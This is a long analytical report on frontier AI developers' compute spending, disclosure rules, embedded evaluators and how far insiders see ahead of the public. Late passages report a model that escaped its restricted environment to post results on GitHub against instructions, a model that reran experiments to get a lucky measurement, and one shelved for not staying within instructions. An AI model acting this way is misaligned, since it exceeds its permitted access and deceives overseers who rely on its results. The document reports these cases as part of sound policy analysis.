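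When Anthropic uses scarce chips for training instead of serving customers, it could give up revenue worth several times the chips' rent. In that half-year, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue from $2.38 billion of computation for paying customers, or almost $7 per dollar of computation. Some customers would pay less than that average, however, and selling to them has other costs.

### What the accounts reveal

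Until 2026, outsiders knew what OpenAI and Anthropic spent mostly from leaks. The prospectus for Anthropic's share offering made it possible to check some of them. Epoch AI had used press reports that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025. The prospectus gave $7.3 billion for computing capacity, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. For 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cited reports of about $3 billion in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second. The prospectus gave $8.95 billion for both quarters combined. The categories may not match exactly, but the leaked figures were accurate enough for most purposes.

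Press accounts of the filings can also be misread. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* reports "an additional US$5 billion in computing costs in the third quarter", which appears not to be the quarter's total. Revenue was $16.96 billion, so a total of $5 billion would mean that revenue per dollar of computing costs rose from $2.08 in the second quarter to $3.39, but the article says this ratio fell.

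The $5 billion is more likely an increase over the previous quarter. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* gives second-quarter revenue as $11.6 billion. At $2.08 of revenue per dollar spent on computation, that means Anthropic spent about $5.6 billion on computation. Adding $5 billion brings third-quarter spending to $10.6 billion, or $1.60 of revenue per dollar. This also fits Anthropic's move from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million.

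The filing also lists what Anthropic has promised to spend. Tom's Hardware added up the named contracts and got roughly $800 billion, and The Business Times later reported nearly $900 billion. The contracts include about $161 billion to lease Google chips through Broadcom, at least $114.5 billion to Google and at least $110 billion to Amazon. Anthropic generally can't cancel these three unless the supplier breaks the contract. It can leave its deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, with 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027.

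These commitments are a better guide to future capacity than to the price of any model, because they run for up to ten years and cover research and serving customers as well as training. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest together average $103 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's annual revenue at the second-quarter rate. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its computing bill in late 2026 partly reflects what it expected in 2025.

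Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November and sold about 956 million of them itself, raising $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). At Epoch AI's estimated cost per gigawatt, that would pay for about two gigawatts of IT power if Anthropic built its own sites.

OpenAI has not made a comparable public filing, but its audited accounts for 2025 leaked. According to capefearadvisors' summary of reporting by the writer Ed Zitron, which the Financial Times verified, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and close to half of those costs went to Microsoft. That share is a little under $17 billion, similar to Epoch AI's figure of $16.3 billion for OpenAI's cloud spending that year. The match is only approximate, because OpenAI also rented from other companies and may have paid Microsoft for other things. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the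 company would spend $50 billion on computation in 2026, about three times Epoch AI's figure for 2025.

A developer's suppliers can also reveal its contracts. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a summary for investors written before Anthropic's prospectus was public, notes that SpaceX's filing disclosed a contract under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year. The contract covers all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. If the whole sum were for Colossus 1, which has 276,000 H100-equivalents, the rent would be $6.20 per H100-equivalent hour. The actual rate must be lower, but Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium. By May 2026, chip rents in general had risen by about 30% since the start of the year.

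Nvidia's annual report mentions one "AI research and deployment company" that contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers, but it doesn't give the amount. Epoch AI concludes that this company is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

Cloud companies' disclosures inform the assumptions behind cost estimates. CoreWeave, which rents chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed in May 2025 that its hardware earned nothing during the roughly three months it took to install, which is 5% of a five-year life. By late 2025 the company had cut the delay to weeks.

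The capital cost of a cluster appears in its owner's accounts. Oracle owns the chips at Stargate Abilene, and at $26 billion per gigawatt, the site's 824 megawatts would hold about $21 billion of servers and network equipment. OpenAI rents this equipment, so its accounts show payments spread over time instead of the full price of the cluster. They also don't show the cost of the models it trains there, unless OpenAI chooses to report that separately.

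## What must developers disclose about training, and to whom?

Developers used to publish the figures that outsiders now have to estimate. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of parameters (175 billion), the number of training tokens (300 billion), the type of chip and the total computation (3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP). OpenAI withheld all of this for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as the reasons. OpenAI planned to share more details with some third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

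Other developers later disclosed less. Meta described the training of Llama 3 in detail in 2024 but released no technical report for Llama 4 a year later, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Google published its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers raised the issue.

Companies still publish some engineering details, such as how often hardware problems interrupt training, but these don't reveal the size of a training run. Nvidia's chief executive gave the approximate number of chips for GPT-6 Astra.

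### The Transparency Index

The most systematic check of what developers publish is an annual index by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. For its third edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Nine of these concern computation:

- the amount used in the final training run
- the amount including experiments
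- the length of the run
- the number and type of chips
- the company that supplied them
- energy use
- carbon emissions
- water use
- how the developer divides its computation among teams

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted their own reports. The researchers compiled the other six, including those for Anthropic and xAI, from public documents, with an AI agent helping them search. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their results, and their challenges raised the average score by almost 10 points.

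The results for computation, converted here from percentages, were poor:

| Companies | Compute indicators met, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 4 |
| Meta, AI21 Labs | 2 |
| Google, xAI, Amazon, Alibaba | 1 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, Midjourney | 0 |

Nine companies got the point for naming their compute provider, and no other company got any compute points. Google, xAI, Amazon and Alibaba each got only one compute point, so it must have been for naming their provider. Google and Amazon run their own data centres, so the public learns almost nothing when they name their provider.

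Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computation their final training runs used, and neither company trains frontier models. IBM put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million. Wan, Klyman and colleagues note that developers were most secretive about the models that used the most computation, according to Epoch AI's estimates. They also found that model cards, the documents developers publish alongside a model, generally omit basic facts such as the model's size.

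The average score over all 100 indicators was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. These averages probably exaggerate the latest decline, because the researchers made many indicators stricter and kept only nine unchanged, and because half as many companies submitted reports in 2025 as in 2024. Better evidence of a decline comes from companies that stopped publishing something they had published before. For example, AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for its model in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025.

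The index may also understate what some companies have made public. For xAI, the researchers looked at websites, model cards, papers and regulatory filings, but many of the known figures about its clusters come from Elon Musk's posts. The scores are for models current in May 2025, before the 2026 share-offering documents revealed what Anthropic spends.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it, so a notification can arrive before training ends.

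Developers must also keep technical documentation that includes the training computation, the training time and the energy used. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request it. The public gets much less, mainly a summary of the training data and the Commission's list of models with systemic risk. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

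The threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is low for current hardware. At the speed Nvidia measured when training DeepSeek-V3, 100,000 GB200 GPUs would reach it in about 27 hours. The threshold can also miss capable models. DeepSeek-V3 took a third of that compute, while Llama 3.1 405B, which was no better, took almost four times the threshold. The Commission can designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk, but it would first have to learn of the model without a notification from the developer.

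### The US reporting order of 2023

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the Commerce Department about models they had trained, or planned to train, with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. They had to report how they protected these models and what their safety tests had found.

The order also covered clusters. Anyone who acquired or owned one with a theoretical peak of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second had to report its location and computing capacity. In H100-equivalents, that is

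10<sup>20</sup> ÷ (1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 50,500

President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report computing clusters above a set capacity to the federal government. Stargate Abilene has about 20 times that capacity. The reports would have given the government the numbers that Epoch AI has to estimate for large American clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalised its proposed rule for quarterly reports. The reports would have been confidential, so the public would have learned little from them directly.

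### California, New York and Illinois

State laws have partly filled the gap, although they mainly concern safety practices. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, both laws apply to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and place extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

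The amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the threshold as well as the original run. When a developer releases a frontier model, it has to publish a transparency report with:

- its website and a way to contact it
- the release date
- the languages and types of output the model supports
- the intended uses and any restrictions on them

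Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also publish a framework describing how they manage these risks, including those from using models internally. California requires the same frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

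Developers do not have to disclose the amount of computation. They need to know it to tell whether the law applies, and The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises companies to record their computing assumptions in a memorandum, but a developer can keep that memorandum in its own files. If the law requires a developer to publish a report, the model took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But a published report is only weak evidence that a model passed that threshold, since developers may voluntarily publish similar reports for smaller models.

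The state itself receives more than the public does. In New York, a new office called DIGIT, within the Department of Financial Services, will receive:

- reports of serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while an imminent danger to life must go to a suitable authority within 24
- summaries, normally every three months, of large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use
- a registration that names the company, its main owners and its contacts

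The incident reports and internal-use assessments are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law. From 2028, DIGIT will publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents to its Office of Emergency Services. Its law also protects whistleblowers.

Illinois's SB 315, which also starts in 2027, has requirements similar to California's and adds independent audits of whether developers comply, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The laws in California and New York don't give auditors a legal role.

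The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, plus $1,000 a day for failing to register. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A company that kept up that rate for a year would face a maximum fine of around $2 billion under the EU's 3% rule.

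New York could ask developers for more without passing another law, because the act lets DIGIT consider additional reporting or publication requirements that further safety and transparency. This is probably the easiest legal way to get a compute figure from developers in the United States, though they might well dispute whether DIGIT's power extends that far.

### Who learns what

| Recipient | What the recipient learns | Does it include training computation? |
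|---|---|---|
| The public | Safety frameworks, transparency reports and, in the EU, a summary of training data | No |
| EU AI Office | Notifications above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and technical documentation on request | Yes |
| State offices in California and New York | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | No, beyond the fact that the developer is above 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Auditors and evaluators | Compliance records in Illinois, or whatever access their contract with a developer provides | Possibly, but they may be unable to publish it |
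| Local authorities | Buildings, generators and other equipment in permit applications | No, only clues to the site's capacity |

Of these recipients, only the AI Office has a legal right to the compute figure for a particular model. A town that approves a data centre may know exactly which generators it will have but not whether its chips will be used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

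### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies with about as much access as employees have. He committed Anthropic to doing this, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic first named the consulting company Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

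The arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, looks stronger. Six of its researchers have work laptops, office space and access roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. It can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of material, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

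The architecture exception could cover the number of active parameters, which outsiders use to estimate the size of a training run. METR might know exactly how large a run was and still be unable to publish the numbers needed to calculate it.

METR published an independent report on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, but with redactions, so readers could only partly check its conclusions. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR stated that "some of the key findings that most informed our conclusions about risk were redacted", including an analysis of what might slow progress.

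OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations can see some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers, including checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and it plans to publish two reports.

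OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. That criticism seems right on the published terms, because OpenAI decides what access to give for each assessment, while an evaluator with employee-level access could follow up on something unexpected.

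### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 goes further in one respect, because it also includes Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The whole document is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). It asks each company for four layers of control:

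1. monitoring of models during training and use, for instance for dangerous abilities in hacking or biology
2. an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
3. an external auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the findings

Information about training mostly stays with the company and the auditor it hires. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't provide for a common auditor appointed by the government or a single method of testing. The companies are to work out standards among themselves. A presidential order in June 2026 had already set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release.

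Two months after the signing, much of the accord was still only planned. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and said they would "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. OpenAI presents its agreements with the four evaluators as part of fulfilling the accord, so it had at least started on the third layer.

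### The case for secrecy

Competition is the most convincing reason to keep compute figures secret. A model's training computation and its test scores together show how efficiently its developer trains. If OpenAI had announced in August 2025 that GPT-5 took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, its rivals would have had good evidence that additional post-training was worth more than a larger pre-training run. The rivals could then have skipped some expensive experiments.

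However, such secrets don't last long. Epoch AI reached the same conclusion about GPT-5 from public evidence within about a month, and rivals can also learn from suppliers and from people they hire. Wan, Klyman and colleagues suggest that companies see their computing resources as an important competitive advantage, but they attribute much of the variation in disclosure to company choice. IBM and Writer show that a developer can publish all the information about computation that the index covers. Their example is weaker evidence about what OpenAI could publish without losing an advantage over rivals, since rivals have little reason to copy an 8-billion-parameter model.

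The risk of theft is a stronger reason to withhold some details than others. Someone trying to steal a model's parameters would gain little from knowing that training took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but could use a description of the storage system or of who has access to it. A detailed account of the architecture would also help a rival that wanted to build the same model. Companies can be open about security without showing thieves how to get in. Eight of the 13 companies in the index described how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, even though both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

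Anyone can see the largest sites in satellite images, so security is a poor reason to hide where sites are or roughly how big they are. Security is a better reason to withhold which building holds the checkpoints or which power line a run depends on.

### The case for disclosure

Laws with FLOP thresholds depend on a training compute figure that often only the developer knows. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If that is right to within a factor of three, the true figure could be anywhere from 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 4.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and an outsider couldn't tell whether the model was above the threshold in California and New York. A regulator needs some way to check the figure a developer reports, even if that figure isn't public.

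Public disclosure would help forecasters. Wan, Klyman and colleagues argue that the cost of building a model is fundamental to reasoning about where AI costs are heading, and that outsiders find it very hard to estimate. The two companies that disclosed it divided their spending very differently. IBM spent about 40% on data, 40% on experiments and other research computing, and 20% on the final run, while Writer spent about 80% on the final run. Equivalent figures from the frontier developers would replace outsiders' rough estimates of the final run's share, which range from 10% to 23% and cover only three companies.

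Disclosure also affects public consent. People who live near a site bear the noise, the pollution and some of the pressure on the grid, yet ten of the 13 companies in the index disclosed none of the key information about the environmental impact of building their models. A town deciding on a permit mainly needs to know the site's peak power, water use and generators, and a model's FLOP total would hardly change its decision. That total matters more for the consent of the wider public, which is asked to accept the risks of more powerful systems without knowing how fast developers are scaling them up.

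### Proposals that serve both

One answer is to give some audiences more detail than others. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which preceded SB 53, points to the international safety commitments made in Seoul in 2024, under which companies publish some information and share more with trusted parties such as their home governments. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to models that developers use internally, whether before release or without ever releasing them. They list what developers should disclose about these models' capabilities, use, safeguards and governance, and weigh the risks of disclosing each item. They intend the list for both public documents and private reports to regulators.

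*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes considerably further, proposing that developers notify the government before a frontier training run. The threshold would start at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and rise over time. Companies would also report large data centres and large foreign cloud-computing jobs, and only developers that accepted oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems. These rules would restore much of what the 2023 order required and add the power to refuse permission for training.

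Confidential reports help regulators much more than forecasters. A regulator could publish totals for the whole industry, as New York plans to do for safety incidents. But there are only about five frontier developers, so a company could subtract its own figure from the total and learn a lot about the others.

A better rule might have every developer publish each model's training computation a year after release, rounded to one significant figure. Frontier training computation has grown about fivefold a year, so the newest runs would by then be about five times larger, and rivals would gain little from the figure. It would still be far more precise than many current estimates, and an auditor could confirm it without publishing anything else. Forecasters would have a reliable record of past runs but would still have to estimate the newest and largest ones.

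## What do insiders see that the public does not, and how much earlier?

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI until that April, published a 165-page essay called *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that AI would soon match and then exceed human intelligence. He wrote that perhaps "a few hundred people" understood this, most of them in San Francisco and the AI companies.

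Insiders may see developments earlier because they know facts nobody else has, or because they take public trends more seriously than most people do. Outsiders can extend a published trend line themselves, but they have to wait for someone to disclose a private fact.

Aschenbrenner's account of his sources suggests that he relied mostly on public trends. He said he used public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) quotes a representative who says that Aschenbrenner's discussions of AI scaling are "based on public information and industry trends". But gossip among AI researchers can include private facts, so neither statement rules out that he used some.

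The people Goldman interviewed mostly describe a shared belief rather than a secret. An AI governance expert said Aschenbrenner had written up what was "already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs". Sholto Douglas, a friend of Aschenbrenner's at Anthropic, said many researchers focused on each new model, while Aschenbrenner was willing to "really bet on the exponential".

When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many investors sold AI shares. Graham Duncan, who invests in Aschenbrenner's hedge fund and advises it, says the fund had already been following DeepSeek and bought shares instead. DeepSeek had published its models and technical reports, so following its progress depended more on paying attention than on having private information. Duncan has an interest in giving this account, but it fits what was public at the time.

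Still, people inside the companies do have private evidence, and some of it bears directly on forecasts.

### Loss curves and predictions from small runs

Engineers can watch the loss, the model's average prediction error, fall during a training run. If it follows the expected curve, they learn within weeks that their method still works at the new scale. If it flattens early, the data, the software or the method may be at fault. Outsiders have to judge from the finished model, usually months later.

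The expected curve comes from smaller runs. For GPT-4, OpenAI trained models in the same way with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation and fitted a formula to their losses:

L(C) = a × C<sup>b</sup> + c

C is the training computation, and c is the error that would remain no matter how much computation the developer used. The exponent b is negative, so the rest of the error shrinks as C grows.

Suppose a developer does three small runs with 10,000, 1,000 and 100 times less computation than a planned large run, and their losses are 2.6, 1.8 and 1.4. The first tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by 0.8 and the second by 0.4. If each further tenfold increase brings half the improvement of the one before, the two increases needed to reach the large run will lower the loss by 0.2 and 0.1. The developer can therefore expect a loss of 1.1 from the large run before paying for it.

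OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run started, without using any partial results, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* shows the actual loss almost exactly on the predicted curve. If the leaked run length of 90 to 100 days is right, OpenAI made this prediction around May 2022, about ten months before the public saw the model.

Loss alone doesn't tell anyone how well a model writes code. OpenAI therefore also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models with at least 1,000 times less computation:

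average of −ln(pass rate) = α × C<sup>−k</sup>

A smooth curve of this kind can hide a large change in usefulness. Suppose a small model solves each problem in 10% of its attempts. The negative natural logarithm of its pass rate, −ln(0.1), is 2.3. If this number halves with every tenfold increase in computation, it falls to 0.29 after three increases, and the pass rate rises to 75%. Someone who had tried only the small model would probably not expect such a large improvement.

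Predicting a model's performance from smaller models does not always work. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. Another test measures whether a model can judge a past decision without being misled by its outcome. Earlier models had done worse on it as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so an insider extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

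### Checkpoints, failures and orders

Developers also test checkpoints during a training run. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, early signs in training suggested that the model would have very strong general abilities. Anthropic was worried enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour safety review before many employees could use an early version.

Anthropic also has scores that outsiders lack. It adapted Epoch AI's method for combining many benchmarks into one index, using about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. By this measure, its models had recently improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the researchers split the trend. Knowing about this acceleration would help a forecaster, but the range is wide, partly because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the new model precisely.

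Insiders also learn from failed runs, which developers rarely announce. Suppose a developer tries a new method in five large runs, four fail, and the fifth becomes a product. Insiders know the method worked once in five attempts, while outsiders see only the success and may expect the next run to succeed too. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a long gap between releases means a failure, a strategic delay or a model in private use. Final runs use only a minority of developers' research computation, so most of the evidence about what works never reaches the public as a product.

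Chip orders and power contracts help with longer-range forecasts. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the staff who sign its contracts know roughly how much it will have that far ahead. Outsiders can infer many of these orders, but they can rarely tell how a developer will divide the capacity between training runs.

Developers guard that information. Charnock and colleagues note that a disclosure about a model's origins could alert competitors to a new pre-training run well before release. Even a total chip count can be sensitive. Several researchers told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had casually mentioned the number of OpenAI's GPUs to the head of another AI company at a party, and that this had shocked people there. Both men denied through spokespeople that the exchange took place.

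### What daily use reveals

Employees who use an unreleased model every day learn things that benchmarks miss. When Anthropic asked technical staff how much Mythos Preview increased their productivity compared with no AI help, the answers varied widely and averaged about fourfold. In a separate survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it asked follow-up questions, as they had for the previous model.

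Insiders' first impressions can also be misleading. In the first weeks, employees claimed several times that the model had independently delivered a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than they had seemed or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. A reporter who heard one of these claims in March would have gotten an exaggerated account from a real insider.

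Anthropic also relied mainly on experience from daily work to conclude that the model could not replace its researchers. The model beat the best human results on all the automated research tasks that Anthropic had previously used to rule out such an ability, so those tasks could no longer rule it out. In one session, the user found four factual errors in a technical tutorial the model had written. In another case, the model ran about 160 further experiments on unchanged code to try to get a lucky measurement. An outsider who knew only the scores would probably have overestimated the model.

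### The circles of insiders

The team that trains a model sees the most, including the loss, the failures, the checkpoints and the changes in method, but it mostly sees these only for its own company's models. An OpenAI researcher who wants to know the size of Anthropic's next run has to estimate it from much the same evidence that Epoch AI uses, plus gossip and what newly hired colleagues are free to tell. So no team sees the whole frontier, and someone who knows one company's results in detail may be tempted to assume that its rivals are at the same point.

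Other employees may use the finished model without knowing why it is better. Anthropic's assessors had to interview the people behind the advances in Mythos Preview to find out whether earlier models had contributed, so most of the company's staff probably did not know. Those interviewed said they had done the work without significant AI help. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least substantiate publicly, because the details are sensitive.

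Access to the model may be restricted as well. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes "limited, monitored internal use" of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Many OpenAI employees may never have tried it. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose roughly how many people can use their internal models and how senior those people are.

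Cloud and chip suppliers know how many chips a developer has ordered, when they will arrive and perhaps how much power they draw. Nvidia's chief executive, for example, could give an approximate chip count for GPT-6 Astra. A large supplier also sees orders from several developers, while a developer sees only its own. But a supplier does not normally see a model's loss or test results, so it may know that a training run was large but not whether it worked.

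Investors receive financial plans and demand forecasts, which can show how much capacity a developer expects to have. But these documents come from a company that wants to raise money, and they seldom contain detailed evidence about a training run.

Outside evaluators learn what a model can do before most people have heard of it. METR and Epoch AI both tested Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it. In another external test, which used an unpublished machine-learning problem, the model rediscovered four of the five key insights, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, rediscovered two. The people who set the problem estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test those four.

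Evaluators often work under tight limits, though. The testers had so little time that Anthropic treats the results as a lower bound. Some evaluators see mainly a company's safeguards, from which they can learn little about its next training run. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, according to Charnock and colleagues, and the British and American government institutes for AI testing received unreleased versions of the filters that block harmful requests.

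Reporters hear from people in all these groups and can combine what they learn. Their reports of Anthropic's spending were fairly close to the figures in its later prospectus. But a reporter usually gets fragments and often can't check them. Goldman found two people who said they had overheard the remark about OpenAI's GPUs and two participants who denied it, and her readers can't tell who is right.

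### The lead in dated cases

The table compares each model's earliest known date inside the company with the date when the developer or the press told the public about it.

| Model | Earliest known date inside | Public account | Lead | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | training finished, August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 6½ to 7½ months | 14 March 2023 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | first broad internal use, 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 6 weeks | selected partners only |
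| OpenAI's long-horizon model | unknown | mathematical result around May 2026, safety failures on 20 July | unknown | none by 20 July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | unknown | 7 August 2026 | unknown | began 3 September 2026 |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | unknown | September 2026 | unknown | none by early October 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | unknown | 28 September 2026 | unknown | planned for October 2026, then shelved |

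*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reports that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 gives the date its training ended, and OpenAI spent the following months testing and adjusting the model. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, called the release "much anticipated", so people outside OpenAI expected a new model but did not know how good it was.

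The insiders' leads for GPT-4 and Mythos Preview have different starting points. The six weeks for Mythos Preview begin when Anthropic's staff started using an early version, while development continued, so counting from the end of training would make the lead even shorter. Either way, the public learned about Mythos Preview much sooner than it had learned about GPT-4. But one model from each of two companies is too little to show that leads in general have become shorter.

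The public may also learn about a model before being able to use it. OpenAI announced and released GPT-4 on the same day, but Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general use because it could find and exploit weaknesses in software. In June 2026, Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked high-risk tasks, while Mythos 5, which lacked some of these safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners. Ordinary customers therefore got access to a model of this class about three and a half months after Anthropic's staff did, and only with the full safeguards.

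During the six weeks before the announcement, Anthropic's published risk reports covered no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, so anyone who relied on them was judging the company by an older and weaker model. The public still doesn't know which research advances made the newer model more capable, so insiders remain ahead on that information.

OpenAI knew about security failures involving its long-horizon model at least several weeks before the public did. In about May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. On 20 July, it disclosed that the same model had got around security restrictions and that the company had paused internal access for a time. By then, employees had been using the model again for several weeks.

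Part of the model's work had already become public. In an internal test, OpenAI gave the model a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible and told it to post its results only to the company's chat system. The challenge's own instructions were to post results on the website GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted its method there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. They had learned a useful training technique from an unreleased model, but little about its other abilities.

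A safety policy can shorten insiders' lead over the public, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, almost four weeks before the first customers got access to the model, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that it might reach the company's highest risk level for hacking.

Even less is public about the last two models in the table, neither of which has a known date for the end of training or the first internal use. In September OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had produced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and in October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the model. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its instructions.

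The growth of training compute gives a rough idea of how much insiders' head start matters. If compute grows fivefold a year, the frontier moves by a factor of 2.6 in seven months but only 1.2 in six weeks. Even Epoch AI's "confident" estimates of the compute used to train individual models may be wrong by a factor of 3, so knowing the true size of past runs could improve an outsider's compute-based forecast more than hearing about the newest run six weeks sooner. This reasoning doesn't apply to new training methods, which can make past trends misleading at any time.

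### Why the lead could grow

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models within the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper from Apollo Research, argues that companies will deploy their most advanced future systems internally first. It cites GPT-4, OpenAI's voice-imitation system Voice Engine, and a model Anthropic had in 2022 as past examples.

Apollo's definition of internal deployment covers systems available only within the developing company. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does sensitive work there, such as AI research or producing training data, even if the public can use it too. Apollo's definition is better for measuring how far insiders are ahead of the public, but the broader one is better for studying how models affect research, since a released model can also speed up work on its successor.

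The argument for a growing lead runs as follows:

1. A new model helps the company's researchers work faster.
2. The next model arrives sooner and helps them more.
3. The company gains from this even if it releases neither model, and keeping them private denies the same help to its rivals.

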